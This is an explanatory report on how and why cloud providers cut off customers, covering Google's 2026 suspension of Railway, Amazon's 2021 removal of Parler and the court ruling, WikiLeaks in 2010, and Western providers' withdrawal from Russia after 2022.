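# Cloud Providers Cutting Off Customers: What the Cases Show About the Power of Compute Owners

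## What does it mean for a cloud provider to cut off a customer?

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing, storage and software running in its own data centres. Its customers reach the machines over the internet, pay for what they use and own none of the hardware, so the provider can stop the service. A cutoff is a provider's deliberate withdrawal of some or all service from a customer. Since 2021, several providers have cut off customers for political, legal or ethical reasons. Amazon removed the social network Parler, Western providers withdrew from Russia to varying degrees, and Microsoft restricted an Israeli military unit. How much power a cutoff gives the provider depends partly on what the customer was renting.

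### What customers rent, and from whom

At the most basic level, the customer rents disk space and a virtual machine (a slice of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer), then installs whatever it likes. Customers who work with AI also rent accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the calculations AI models need. For more money, the provider will run a database or get the customer's code working online. Providers also sell finished software, such as email, where the customer only logs in. The newest product is access to AI models. The customer's program sends a request to a model on the provider's machines and gets an answer, but the customer never holds a copy of the model.

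How much a customer can recover after a cutoff depends on the product. A customer that rents raw machines and keeps copies of its software and data elsewhere can install both with another provider. An organisation with ten years of mail in a provider's email system has to export it before moving, which requires being able to log in. A customer that rents an AI model can take only its own requests and records, and has to adapt its programs to a different model.

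Three American companies sell most of this: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the main members of a group known as hyperscalers. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy Research Group estimates that put AWS at 26 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft at 19 percent and Google at 16 percent. Together they took 61 percent of the $168 billion spent that quarter. Their combined share had been 62 percent a year earlier, and the market had since grown by 55 percent. Over that year Google gained three points and AWS lost three. Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 percent each, and SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in 2026, had 3 percent. The AI developer Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, had 2 percent each.

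These are shares of sales, and they cover only part of what customers depend on. Synergy counts infrastructure, developer platforms and privately hosted clouds, going by the definition in *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share* (2017). Microsoft's 19 percent therefore leaves out email and office software, the products for which many governments and firms rely on it most. Some smaller sellers, such as Snowflake, a data company with about 1 percent, also run on the hyperscalers' machines. So the figures probably understate how much customers depend on the three companies.

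### How a cutoff proceeds

A cutoff usually starts when the provider flags an account, perhaps for an unpaid bill, a complaint, or activity that its monitoring software associates with fraud. Either a person or a program may then decide what happens next. The contract normally includes an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and lets the provider suspend service if the customer breaches it. Wrongful flags are an old problem. 9to5Google reported that Google once promised to change who could suspend a cloud account, retrain the teams that review flagged accounts, and re-evaluate the signals it used to spot fraud.

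A flag on one product can cut a customer off from the others. In *Urgent* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a user said that an automated flag on one project in AI Studio, Google's tool for building on its AI models, locked them out of their entire cloud account. This is one person's unconfirmed story, but it fits the way providers organise access to all their products through one account.

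When a provider cuts off a customer, the customer's logins stop working, and so do the keys that identify its software to the provider. If AWS suspends an account, every request from the customer's software fails, as David C explained on AWS's forum in reply to *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*. The customer may get no warning. When Google suspended SSLMate, a small firm that manages security certificates for websites, its founder found a screen listing Google Cloud as entirely unavailable. Google sent no email about the initial suspension and never gave a reason, the founder wrote in *Google suspended SSLMate's Cloud account again* (2025). Twelve hours after the screen appeared, automated messages announced that the firm's projects were back, but the founder could not log in for another seven hours.

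Providers differ in how they treat a suspended customer's running machines. According to David C., AWS leaves them running at first but blocks the customer's access and keeps charging for them. Google stopped the machines outright when it suspended the hosting company Railway in 2026.

Stored data lasts longest, but while it remains on the provider's disks the customer can neither use it nor copy it out. AWS gives a suspended customer 30 days to get the account reinstated and then closes it. Sixty days later, the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the contents, so the customer has about three months from suspension before the data is lost. (AWS's instructions give a customer who closes an account by choice 90 days to reopen it.) Three months is a reasonable amount of time to settle a bill, but it is much less help to a business that needs its customer records the same day. A backup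 kept in the same account is also inaccessible.

In 2024 Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in a notorious case of sudden deletion. The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026) recounts that Google's staff had left a setting blank when they created the cloud, so the software gave it a fixed term and automatically deleted it when the term ended. Google acknowledged the failure in a joint statement with the fund and published the results of an internal review in *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). This was not a cutoff, because nobody had decided to stop serving UniSuper.

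### Six forms of withdrawal

Suspension is one way a provider can withdraw service. The others differ mainly in how much time they leave the customer.

| Form | What the provider does | What the customer keeps at first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new customers | Stops opening accounts for some group | Existing customers keep everything |
| Not renewing | Lets a contract run out | Full service until the end date |
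| Disabling single services | Switches off particular products | The rest of the account |
| Suspending an account | Blocks the whole account, reversibly | Stored data, but out of reach |
| Terminating a contract | Ends the agreement for good | Whatever time the contract allows for moving out |
| Blocking a country | Refuses everyone in a place, whatever they have done | Anything from a wind-down period to nothing |

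The boundaries between these forms of cutoff are not always clear. On AWS, a suspension automatically becomes a closure after 30 days. Amazon and Parler argued in court over whether Amazon had suspended or terminated their contract, because the notice requirements for each were different. A provider can also combine forms by refusing new customers in a country while letting existing customers' contracts run out.

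A narrower cutoff does not always do less damage, because a customer that loses one service out of fifty may have built its work around that one. But it reliably costs the provider less, since the customer keeps paying for the other forty-nine.

### Google and Railway, May 2026

Railway sells software developers a platform that gets their code running online. In May 2026 it had more than three million users and was spending about $2 million a month with Google. On 19 May Google suspended Railway's main account. The fullest description of the incident is *Incident Report*, by two of Railway's staff, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026). Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

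Railway's monitoring detected the first failures at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers had found the cause by 22:19. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, so the account itself was cut off for about twenty minutes. (Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, which does not fit with failures ten minutes earlier.)

The outage lasted about eight hours. Reinstating the account did not restart what was in it, so Railway had to wait for disks, machines and network connections to recover separately. The last disks were ready at 23:54, but the machines only began to come back at 01:30, and users could not open Railway's dashboard until 02:55. By then, Railway's recovering systems had sent so many requests to GitHub, the code-hosting site many of its users log in through, that GitHub had begun to limit them, which locked some people out again. Railway moved from repair to monitoring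 at 06:14.

The suspension also made programs unreachable on machines that Google did not own. Railway ran many of its customers' programs on its own hardware and some on AWS, and those machines kept running. But Railway's network found each program by using a directory stored on Google's machines. The network kept temporary copies of the directory, and when those began to expire at 22:35, visitors got error pages for programs that were still running. At the worst point, every program on Railway, in every region, was unreachable.

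Railway had already decided in 2024 to move much of its infrastructure off Google Cloud, after problems that it described as an existential risk to the business, according to Sharwood (2026) in *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*. It kept its API and database there because it judged that much exposure acceptable, The Stack reported.

The suspension also harmed Railway's own customers, who could not retrieve their database backups because the dashboard and the programming interface were both offline. One customer, which ran an application for other businesses, made an emergency move to Microsoft Azure within a day or so, according to InfoQ. *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* (2026) records that the app Quick Reads had its first ever downtime, but its developer decided to stay with Railway.

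Why Google did it is still unclear. Khanduri and De Arkland describe an automated action that hit many accounts, including Railway's by mistake, without warning customers. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) comes closest to giving Google's side. It reports that Google had detected a surge of abuse across a large number of accounts, chiefly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. The two versions conflict on whether Railway was warned. Angelo Saraceno, an engineer at Railway, guessed to Sharwood that the company had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. That seems plausible, since Railway runs other people's code, and if one of them mined cryptocurrency, it would look to Google as if Railway were doing it. Neither company has confirmed his guess.

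Saraceno also said that Railway's contacts at Google were confused and that Google's support team took an hour to engage. An hour's delay is hard to reconcile with the account being restored at 22:29. The confusion is more plausible. It suggests that nobody who knew the customer had reviewed the decision, even though the account was worth about $24 million a year.

Railway responded by planning to spread its database across AWS and its own hardware, and to keep Google only as a backup. If it follows through, a second suspension would cause only minor disruption.

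### When a cutoff gives leverage

Google's cutoff harmed Railway but gave Google no leverage, because Google wanted nothing from Railway. Leverage is the ability to change what a customer does because the customer believes the threat of a cutoff and would lose more from it than from giving in. It requires three conditions.

**The customer would be badly hurt.** Railway clearly met this one. A firm that keeps only old archives with a provider would not.

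**The customer has a poor outside option**, meaning that the best replacement it could get is much worse or would come too late. How poor the option is depends heavily on how much time the customer has. Railway could not replace Google overnight, but it expects to manage with Google in a minor role after some months. Market shares are a rough guide to a customer's alternatives. A customer that loses one hyperscaler can turn to two others of comparable size, unless they object to the customer for the same reason the first one did.

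**The provider can withstand the consequences of acting.** Lost revenue is seldom much of an obstacle. Railway's $2 million a month, or about $6 million a quarter, is roughly 0.02 percent of the $30.7 billion that Google Cloud took in during the third quarter of 2026, by Haranas's figures. The more serious consequences are lawsuits, angry governments and other customers starting to wonder whether they are next. If those are too severe for the provider, the customer has good reason to treat the threat as a bluff.

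Even with all three in place, the provider may not get its way, because the size of the demand also matters. A customer will probably drop a single project if told to, but it may prefer to accept the cutoff and look for other machines if told to abandon the purpose it exists for. Carrying out the threat also tends to keep it from working again, because the customer then makes itself less vulnerable to a cutoff, as Railway did.

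Each of the political cases therefore needs the same five questions:

- Who decided: a program, the company's managers, or a government behind them?
- On what ground did they act: a breach of contract, a legal duty, or an ethical objection?
- How much notice did the customer get?
- What did it lose, and for how long?
- What replaced the lost service, and how soon?

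## What happened when Amazon removed Parler in 2021?

Parler is an American social network that John Matze and Jared Thomson launched in 2018 as a conservative alternative to Twitter, with as little moderation as possible. It ran on AWS. In January 2021, four days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS suspended Parler's account, and the network was offline for five weeks. Parler sued the morning after the suspension, so much of what is known about the case comes from the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), which Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed on 21 January.

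### From complaints to suspension

Parler told the court that it had 15 million accounts and was getting a million downloads a day. The account figure is roughly credible. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (Aliapoulios, Bevensee and colleagues, 2021) covers 13.25 million profiles, though the posts in its dataset came from only 4 million users.

AWS said that around the time of the November 2020 election it began receiving reports that Parler was leaving up posts that encouraged violence. It said it raised the problem with Parler repeatedly in the weeks before the suspension and got no adequate answer. Matze, then Parler's chief executive, swore that AWS had seemed happy to cooperate and even wanted to expand the relationship. Both accounts may be true, since cloud providers' sales staff seldom handle complaints.

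On 8 January Twitter and Facebook banned Trump. Many users expected him to move to Parler, and by Parler's count installations of its app rose by 355 percent. Parler blamed this rush for a backlog of about 26,000 posts that, it conceded, "potentially encouraged violence".

AWS emailed Parler on 9 January to say that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed a real risk to public safety, and that AWS would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. AWS suspended the account that night. Parler had a little over a day's notice, which is more than SSLMate or Railway got from Google but far too little to move a network of that size. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler* reports that Amazon defended the suspension as a last resort. Amazon also acted under pressure from activists and some technology workers, who had been calling on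 Parler's suppliers to drop it.

### The contract

Parler and AWS signed a Customer Services Agreement in June 2018. Section 4.2 required Parler to ensure that nothing its users posted broke AWS's policies, including the acceptable use policy, which banned content that is "defamatory, obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy, or otherwise objectionable". "Otherwise objectionable" could cover almost anything, but the posts AWS showed the court were bad enough that nobody had to argue about the phrase's limits.

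Parler relied on section 7.2(b)(i) of its agreement with AWS, which lets either side terminate if the other commits a material breach and fails to cure it within 30 days of receiving notice. Parler said that it first heard of a material breach hours before it went offline, and that AWS should therefore have given it most of a month more to cure any breach.

The next clause, section 7.2(b)(ii), removes that protection. It allows AWS to terminate immediately on notice, with no time to fix the problem, whenever AWS has the right to suspend the customer under section 6. Section 6 allows AWS to suspend immediately on notice for several reasons, including when AWS determines that the customer is in breach. So a forbidden post that stays up puts Parler in breach of section 4.2, which allows AWS to suspend Parler under section 6 and therefore to terminate it immediately.

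It made no difference whether AWS had "suspended" Parler, as AWS insisted, or "terminated" it, as Parler claimed, because the same facts permitted either. The 30-day period is still in the contract, but AWS never has to apply it to a customer that has broken a policy. Large customers can sometimes negotiate terms that forbid suspension, but Parler had no such terms.

### What the judge decided

Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, an order making AWS restore service while the case went on. It had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that both fairness between the parties and the public interest favoured it. Courts in the western United States also accept a weaker showing on the first point, "serious questions" about the merits, if the hardship falls much more heavily on the side asking. Rothstein judged the request ten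 days into the case, before either party had a chance to demand documents from the other.

Parler alleged that AWS had cut it off to help Twitter, in breach of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that bans agreements in restraint of trade. The claim required an agreement between AWS and Twitter, and Parler had no evidence of one. An AWS executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler. Parler also argued that AWS had left Twitter alone despite identical posts there, but AWS did not host Twitter's main feed. It had announced a deal to do so in December 2020 but had not started. The deal does give AWS a possible motive, which may be why Parler's lawyers alleged a conspiracy, but a motive does not prove an agreement.

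The contract claim failed because of the clauses above. The District Court noted that Parler had not addressed section 7.2(b)(ii) and had never denied that it was in breach when AWS acted. The third claim, that AWS had wrongfully interfered with Parler's business relationships, also failed, because Washington law requires an improper purpose or improper means, and a company that uses its contractual rights in good faith has neither.

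Parler argued that the cutoff would cause irreparable harm because it threatened the company with extinction. Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business can count as irreparable harm. AWS disputed that extinction was likely, and she made no finding on that point because she thought the merits were not a close call. She observed, however, that Parler had weakened its claim of irreparable harm by admitting that money could compensate for much of the damage. She also rejected the idea that the public interest could favour making AWS host incitement so soon after the riot.

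The First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech, played no part because it restrains governments and AWS is a private company. Parler did not claim otherwise. The lawyer Venkat Balasubramani pointed out in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, that the amendment might have helped Amazon, because a court that forces a company to carry speech may itself be violating the company's rights. Amazon had also invoked Section 230, the statute that shields online services from many lawsuits over what they host or remove, but the order does not mention it.

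### How the lawsuits ended

Parler dropped its case on 2 March 2021, though Rothstein had not dismissed it. The *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal Without Prejudice* left Parler free to sue again, and it did so within hours in a Washington state court (MyNorthwest, *Parler drops Amazon lawsuit, then files new one in King County court*, 2021). Parler was back online by then, and the new suit sought damages instead of restored hosting.

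Amazon had the new case moved to federal court the next day, and the two sides spent six months arguing over which court should hear it. A federal court can generally hear a dispute under state law only if the parties are citizens of different states, so Parler's ownership mattered. In September Rothstein sent the case back to the state court in a sealed order. The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court* adds that badly redacted filings had meanwhile revealed the controlling owners, the conservative donors Rebekah and Jennifer Mercer. News coverage stops there, and it is unclear whether the case ended in a settlement, a judgment or neither.

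### Five weeks offline

Matze first guessed that rebuilding would take a week, but other companies did not want Parler as a customer either. Parler said it tried six potential hosts and that all of them were spooked by what AWS had done, according to Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. Oracle and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, both ruled themselves out. Google had already removed Parler's app from its store. Other suppliers left as well, including Twilio, which sent the text messages Parler used to verify its users, and Okta, which managed its staff's logins. Matze also blamed the delay on how heavily the service had depended on Amazon's engineering, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

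Most other cloud providers turned Parler down because they had watched the same riot and feared the same bad publicity. Parler had seemed to have decent alternatives to Amazon, with two other hyperscalers and dozens of smaller firms to choose from.

Parler's website returned on 17 January as a single page without any of the network's functions. PBS's *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* explains that Epik, a company with a history of serving far-right sites, had taken over the registration of Parler's domain name, and that DDoS-Guard, whose listed owners live in Russia, protected the page against attacks. The network itself reopened to existing users on 15 February, 36 days after the deadline in AWS's email. Its new host was SkySilk, a little-known Los Angeles firm that said it did not want to be "judge, jury, and executioner". Users' old posts did not come back,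 though outside researchers had copies of 183 million of them.

### Amazon's part and the app stores' part

Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for better moderation and removed it on 9 January. These removals stopped new installations, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. AWS's suspension then took both the app and the website offline. Amazon was therefore mostly responsible for the five-week outage, though other suppliers that left also contributed.

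Parler had a host again from 15 February 2021, but Apple kept it out of its app store until 17 May and Google until September 2022. Any growth that Parler lost in the spring of 2021 was due more to Apple and Google than to Amazon.

Apple also won a larger concession from Parler than Amazon did. On 25 February, it refused a first request to return because simple searches still turned up racist slurs and Nazi symbols. It let Parler back after Parler built an iPhone version that hid posts it had marked as hate. Google later let Parler back on similar terms. Apple had more leverage because Parler could eventually find another host, but iPhone owners had nowhere else to get apps. Apple also set conditions for Parler's return and could readmit it once it met them, while Amazon had ended the relationship. The concession was narrow, though, since the hidden posts remained visible on Parler's website.

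Some evidence suggests that tighter rules changed what people posted. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared posts from before and after Parler tightened its rules, scoring them with Perspective, a tool that rates text for toxicity and similar qualities. Every score fell, as did links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, but links to other questionable sources rose. Some users had left for other networks in between, and if the angriest left first, their departure accounts for part of the improvement.

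### Where the users went

Parler had about 2.3 million daily users at the time of the cutoff. The best evidence on how the cutoff affected that audience is *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023). It used panels run by the ratings company Nielsen, which pays people to let it track their devices. The panels covered 76,677 Americans on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones. The paper's "fringe" services are Parler and ten other lightly moderated ones, among them Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

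Visits to fringe sites rose across the panels as a whole while Parler was down, but that alone proves little, because news of the riot might have drawn anyone to those sites. The researchers therefore compared people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with people who had spent more than three minutes on other fringe sites but less than that on Parler. They matched the two groups on personal characteristics and earlier activity, which left 344 Parler users and 652 others.

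For each group they worked out how much the chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the period from 11 January to 25 February. The estimated effect of the cutoff is the difference between those two changes:

δ = Δ(Parler users) − Δ(others)

To take invented numbers, if the Parler users' chance of visiting Gab rose by 12 points and the other group's rose by 5, the cutoff would get credit for 7. The method assumes that without the cutoff both groups would have changed by the same amount. They had moved in parallel through December, which makes the assumption reasonable. The results, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals, were these:

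| Daily visits to | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 (−10.4 to −4.4) | −17.6 (−21.7 to −13.5) |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 (5.8 to 15.9) | +15.9 (10.2 to 21.7) |
| All fringe sites, Parler included | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mainstream social media | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users spread across its competitors and visited fringe sites about as often as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues date Parler's return to 25 February, but it had reopened to existing users ten days earlier, so if anything their figures understate how much the shutdown reduced Parler's use.

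The result is evidence against the idea that a host can shrink an audience by removing one site. It does not show whether the removal reduced the risk of more violence, which was Amazon's stated reason. Some Parler users had been calling for another armed march on Washington around Joe Biden's inauguration on 20 January. Scattering them for two weeks could have disrupted those plans even if they all ended up on Telegram, and a count of visits cannot show whether it did. The finding also does not carry over to bans on individuals. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that such bans did reduce attention. An influencer's followers have to find one person again, while Parler's users could choose among ten similar networks that were already running.

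### Parler's decline

The board dismissed Matze on 29 January 2021, while the network was still down. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that downloads fell from 517,000 in December 2020 to 11,000 in June 2021, a drop of 98 percent, even though Parler was in Apple's store for all of June. But downloads were already falling steeply in December, as excitement over the election wore off. The cutoff came during Parler's second surge of interest in three months, and nobody knows how long that surge would have lasted.

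In 2022 Parler's owners set up a parent company, Parlement Technologies, bought a cloud provider and offered hosting to others who feared removal. A sale of Parler to the rapper Kanye West fell through that winter. The media company Starboard bought Parlement in April 2023 and closed Parler the same day, saying that no reasonable person still believed in a Twitter clone just for conservatives. New owners bought Parler that December and planned to relaunch it on a private cloud, without AWS, according to Fortune's *Right-wing social media Parler, shuttered for 8 months, plans relaunch* (2023). It reopened by invitation in 2024. That April its former parent filed for bankruptcy with more than $10 million in debt, as Archer (2024) reported in *Ex-Parler Owner Files For Ch. 11 With Over $10M Debt*. A judge confirmed the plan to liquidate the former parent in August 2025, according to Law360's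 *Parlement Technologies, Inc* (2025).

How much of this is Amazon's fault depends on what Parler was worth before the removal. Parler alleged a valuation of $1 billion in its state lawsuit, Law Street Media reported. Matze later sued the Mercer side over his dismissal, and the 2026 trial produced much lower figures. A valuation expert testified that the company had little value when Matze left and that insiders' estimates in the hundreds of millions were speculation, according to Law360's *Parler Wasn't Worth Much When CEO Was Fired, Jury Told*. In October the jury awarded Matze nearly $11.1 million, including $250,000 in punitive damages, according to Law360's *Parler Ex-CEO Wins $11M Over Ouster From Social Media Site*. If the rest was the price of his 40 percent stake, the whole company was worth about $27 million, though that is a rough inference. Parler may never have been worth much,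 or it may have been worth little in late January 2021 because Amazon had just taken it offline.

### WikiLeaks in 2010

Amazon had done something similar ten years earlier. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables in late November 2010 and moved to Amazon's servers when attackers flooded its site with traffic. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about the site, and Amazon removed it on 1 December. Amazon denied that the government's inquiry was the reason. It said WikiLeaks had broken Amazon's terms because WikiLeaks did not own the documents and publishing them could endanger people.

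WikiLeaks was back on a Swedish host within a day. A collection of documents is much easier to move than a social network with millions of accounts. As with Parler, other suppliers then dropped it too. Within days WikiLeaks had lost its domain-name service and could no longer take donations through PayPal, Visa and MasterCard. Losing donations hurt it for much longer than losing Amazon did.

The WikiLeaks case differs in that a senator's office called Amazon, while no comparable contact is known in Parler's case. Congress could hardly have passed a law ordering Amazon to drop WikiLeaks without a fight over the First Amendment. A phone call from a senator's office is not an order, and if the company then finds a breach of its terms, it is very hard to show that the call influenced the decision.

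### Two readings

Amazon says Parler broke rules it had agreed to. After the ruling, the company said the dispute was about terms of service and not free speech, according to Boing Boing's *Parler loses fight to force Amazon to restore service* (2021). Eric Goldman, a law professor, takes much the same view on his blog. He argues that hosts everywhere have such policies, and that AWS faced legal and reputational risks once it knew people were using its machines to incite violence. Parler could have stayed if it had removed such content, but it had no organised way of doing so, and it had chosen to rely on a single supplier for a service it could not operate without.

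The *Complaint* that opened Parler's state lawsuit calls Amazon and AWS "commercial Goliaths". One can see the point without sympathising with Parler. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union was uneasy about infrastructure companies choosing which lawful sites may exist. Balasubramani, writing alongside Goldman, thought it unfair that a promise of 30 days could come to nothing, and doubted that AWS treats all its customers alike. He wrote that anyone who has tried to get plainly forbidden content taken down knows how unevenly hosts apply their policies, and he had little doubt that current events and public relations had spurred AWS to act.

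The first reading is right about the law, since the contract allowed what AWS did and Parler never seriously contested the breach. But the breach doesn't explain the timing. AWS itself said the offending posts had been up for weeks, and on most days a provider with such a contract can find some customer in breach and leave it alone. The change in January was that being seen to host Parler became more damaging to Amazon. Goldman himself recalls that AT&T once secretly agreed to tolerate a spammer despite its acceptable use policy, and took the spammer offline only when the agreement became public.

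## How far did Western providers cut Russia off after 2022?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and over the next two weeks the largest Western cloud providers stopped taking new Russian customers, though most kept serving existing ones. Microsoft began disconnecting existing business customers in batches only in May 2024, after the European Union had banned the supply of certain software to Russia. Many of Microsoft's Russian customers therefore kept their service for more than two years after the invasion, compared with the little over a day that Amazon gave Parler before cutting it off.

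### What the companies announced in March 2022

| Company | Date | What it stopped | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2 March | All operations in Russia | Lost services and support |
| SAP | 2 March, then 24 March | Sales, then its cloud operations inside Russia | Could move their data abroad, unless under sanctions |
| Microsoft | 4 March | New sales | Mostly kept service |
| AWS | 8 March | New sign-ups | Kept service |
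| Google | 10 March | New Cloud sign-ups and most payments | Kept service, but had trouble paying |

Oracle, an American database and cloud company, went furthest. About three hours after Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked it for support, Oracle tweeted that it had already suspended all operations in Russia (Dave and Dang, 2022, *Oracle suspends operations in Russia, SAP pauses sales*). Its notice to customers, *Update for Russian and Belarusian companies, subsidiaries, and partners*, also rules out workarounds such as subscribing again from another country or getting support through a partner. The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* quotes the director of a Russian computer industry association, who said that Oracle "left more abruptly, along with prepaid licenses", and that distributors and customers ended up suing each other.

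SAP, a German maker of business software, did less than its announcement suggested. Reuters reported that on 24 March SAP said it was shutting down its cloud operations in Russia, a week after its chief executive had defended serving some industries there. The day before the announcement, SAP had written to its Russian customers offering to move their data to data centres abroad, free of charge, so that they could keep using its services. The Kyiv Independent's *Germany's software giant SAP keeps its Russian clients* published the letter and treated it as hypocrisy. SAP replied in April that its contracts obliged it to let every customer not under sanctions choose between having its data deleted, returned or moved out of Russia. Russian companies not under sanctions could therefore remain cloud customers after SAP closed its operations in the country.

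SAP also pointed out that many Russian customers had installed its software on their own computers and could keep running it whatever SAP decided. According to *SAP Exits Russia, Shuts Down Cloud* (Davis, 2022), SAP announced later in April that it would stop supporting that software too. Installed software still runs without support, but it gradually becomes less secure and harder to maintain.

AWS had little in Russia to withdraw. Amazon said it had no data centres or offices there and had long refused to do business with the Russian government. AWS's biggest customers in the country were foreign companies with local development teams, according to AWSInsider (2022). GeekWire reported that an AWS spokesman explained the decision to turn away new customers partly by "the uncertainty and lack of credit available in Russia right now", which is an ordinary commercial reason.

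Microsoft condemned the invasion and said it was working "in lockstep" with the American, EU and British governments. It was stopping many parts of its Russian business to comply with sanctions, but didn't say which parts. Google paused most of its commercial activity in Russia but kept Search, Gmail and YouTube running (Google, 2022).

Providers had a legal reason to turn away new Russian customers but keep existing ones. *The decoupling of Russia* (2022), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, pointed out that a company breaks no contract by declining a sale but may be sued for abandoning an existing customer. AWS could at least accuse Parler of a breach, but a Russian supermarket chain that paid its bills had committed none. If a government bans the service, however, the provider can cite the change in the law as a defense.

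Bruegel also noted that American and EU sanctions did not yet explicitly cover software and online services, so these withdrawals were mostly voluntary. The companies still faced pressure. Sanctions on banks had made it hard for Russians to pay, Ukraine was publicly naming companies, and investors wanted them to leave Russia. One analyst told S&P Global Market Intelligence on 10 March that it was "a matter of when and not if" AWS and Microsoft would cut off their existing customers. Both companies declined to comment.

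### Two more years of service

Russia took some of the next steps itself. In May 2022 Google's Russian subsidiary gave notice that it expected to go bankrupt. Fortune (2022) reported that Google blamed the authorities' seizure of its bank account, and that bailiffs were enforcing a fine of 7.2 billion roubles ($112 million) for failing to remove banned content. This censorship dispute would probably have hurt Google's Russian business even without the voluntary withdrawals.

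Microsoft seems to have tried to stay in Russia. In early 2023 it offered to renew the licences of about a thousand Russian companies that were not under sanctions, according to industry sources in the newspaper Kommersant, as relayed by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). But in August it announced that it would stop renewing licences and accepting payment through local banks. The EU had not yet banned the software, so leaving was still Microsoft's choice, though difficulty getting paid may have made that choice easier. That month Russian media also reported that Google was blocking its office software for companies under American sanctions.

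Technical signs of the exit could also be misleading. Microsoft and Apple no longer connected directly to the Moscow internet exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another. The exchange's chief executive explained in MSK-IX's *Yevgeny Morozov reports on availability of cloud services in Russia* that only the companies' local equipment had gone offline and that the same traffic was reaching Russia through foreign networks.

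### The EU's software ban

On 18 December 2023 the EU adopted its twelfth package of sanctions against Russia. The software ban is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023). It forbids anyone under EU law to sell or provide two kinds of software, directly or indirectly, to the Russian government or to any organisation established in Russia. The European Commission's *Software* (2024) sets out what they are:

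- **Software for managing a business.** This includes systems for planning resources, keeping customer records, analysing company data, running supply chains and managing projects, along with typical components such as accounting and personnel software.
- **Software for design and manufacturing.** This includes computer-aided design and manufacturing, and the modelling of buildings.

The ban covers updates and software that customers get from the cloud, but its list does not include renting a server or disk space. The Commission said the ban was meant to hamper Russian industry by depriving it of the latest software.

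The law gave Russian customers about three months, since companies had until 20 March 2024 to wind up contracts signed before 19 December 2023. Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU and its partner countries had until 20 June, and could then apply for a permit. A European supplier could keep serving a multinational with some Russian branches unless the supplier suspected the software was mainly for use in Russia.

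(Many reports cite a different regulation, 2023/2873, and BleepingComputer (2024) attributes that number to Microsoft's own letter to customers. It passed on the same day but concerns whom the EU can put on its sanctions list, as a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2873 of 18 December 2023 amending Regulation No 269/2014*, makes clear.)

### What Microsoft switched off in 2024

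In early March 2024 Microsoft told Russian business customers that it had to end the affected subscriptions by 20 March, after which customers would lose the products and any data stored in them. A list circulated of more than 50 products, including Azure, Teams, OneDrive, the database SQL Server and the analysis tool Power BI.

Microsoft did not cut off its Russian customers by the EU's deadline. It had reportedly agreed to wait until the end of March so that customers could make other arrangements. On 20 March it was still unclear which products would be blocked and how, according to *Microsoft may not restrict access to cloud products in Russia* (2024) from TASS, Russia's state news agency. Blocking had not begun by 1 April, TASS reported in *Microsoft not yet blocking its cloud products in Russia* (2024). The disconnections began on the evening of 16 May, in batches of five to ten customers,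 according to Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024). That was eight weeks after the EU's deadline, so Microsoft either had unannounced permission to continue or was late.

Nearly all of this comes from one company, Softline, a large Russian distributor of Microsoft's products. It published the letter, passed on the news of the delay and announced the disconnections. Microsoft did not answer reporters' questions. Softline also sells help with moving to Russian software, so it had a reason to alarm its customers. But several other Russian companies told Forbes Russia that they had received the letter, and the mobile operator Tele2 confirmed it by name, according to DCD (2024), a trade publication on data centres. Softline also kept reporting that nothing had been blocked, which was against its commercial interest. Its account of the letter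 and the delay is therefore probably reliable, though its predictions about what Microsoft would do next deserve less trust.

The longer list of products is the main problem. Power BI is clearly business software of the kind the EU banned, and SQL Server could count as a component of it. It is much harder to see why the ban would cover OneDrive, which stores files, or Azure's virtual machines. If Microsoft had switched off everything on the list, it would have been a large case of over-compliance, which means avoiding legal risk by withdrawing service earlier or more widely than the law requires.

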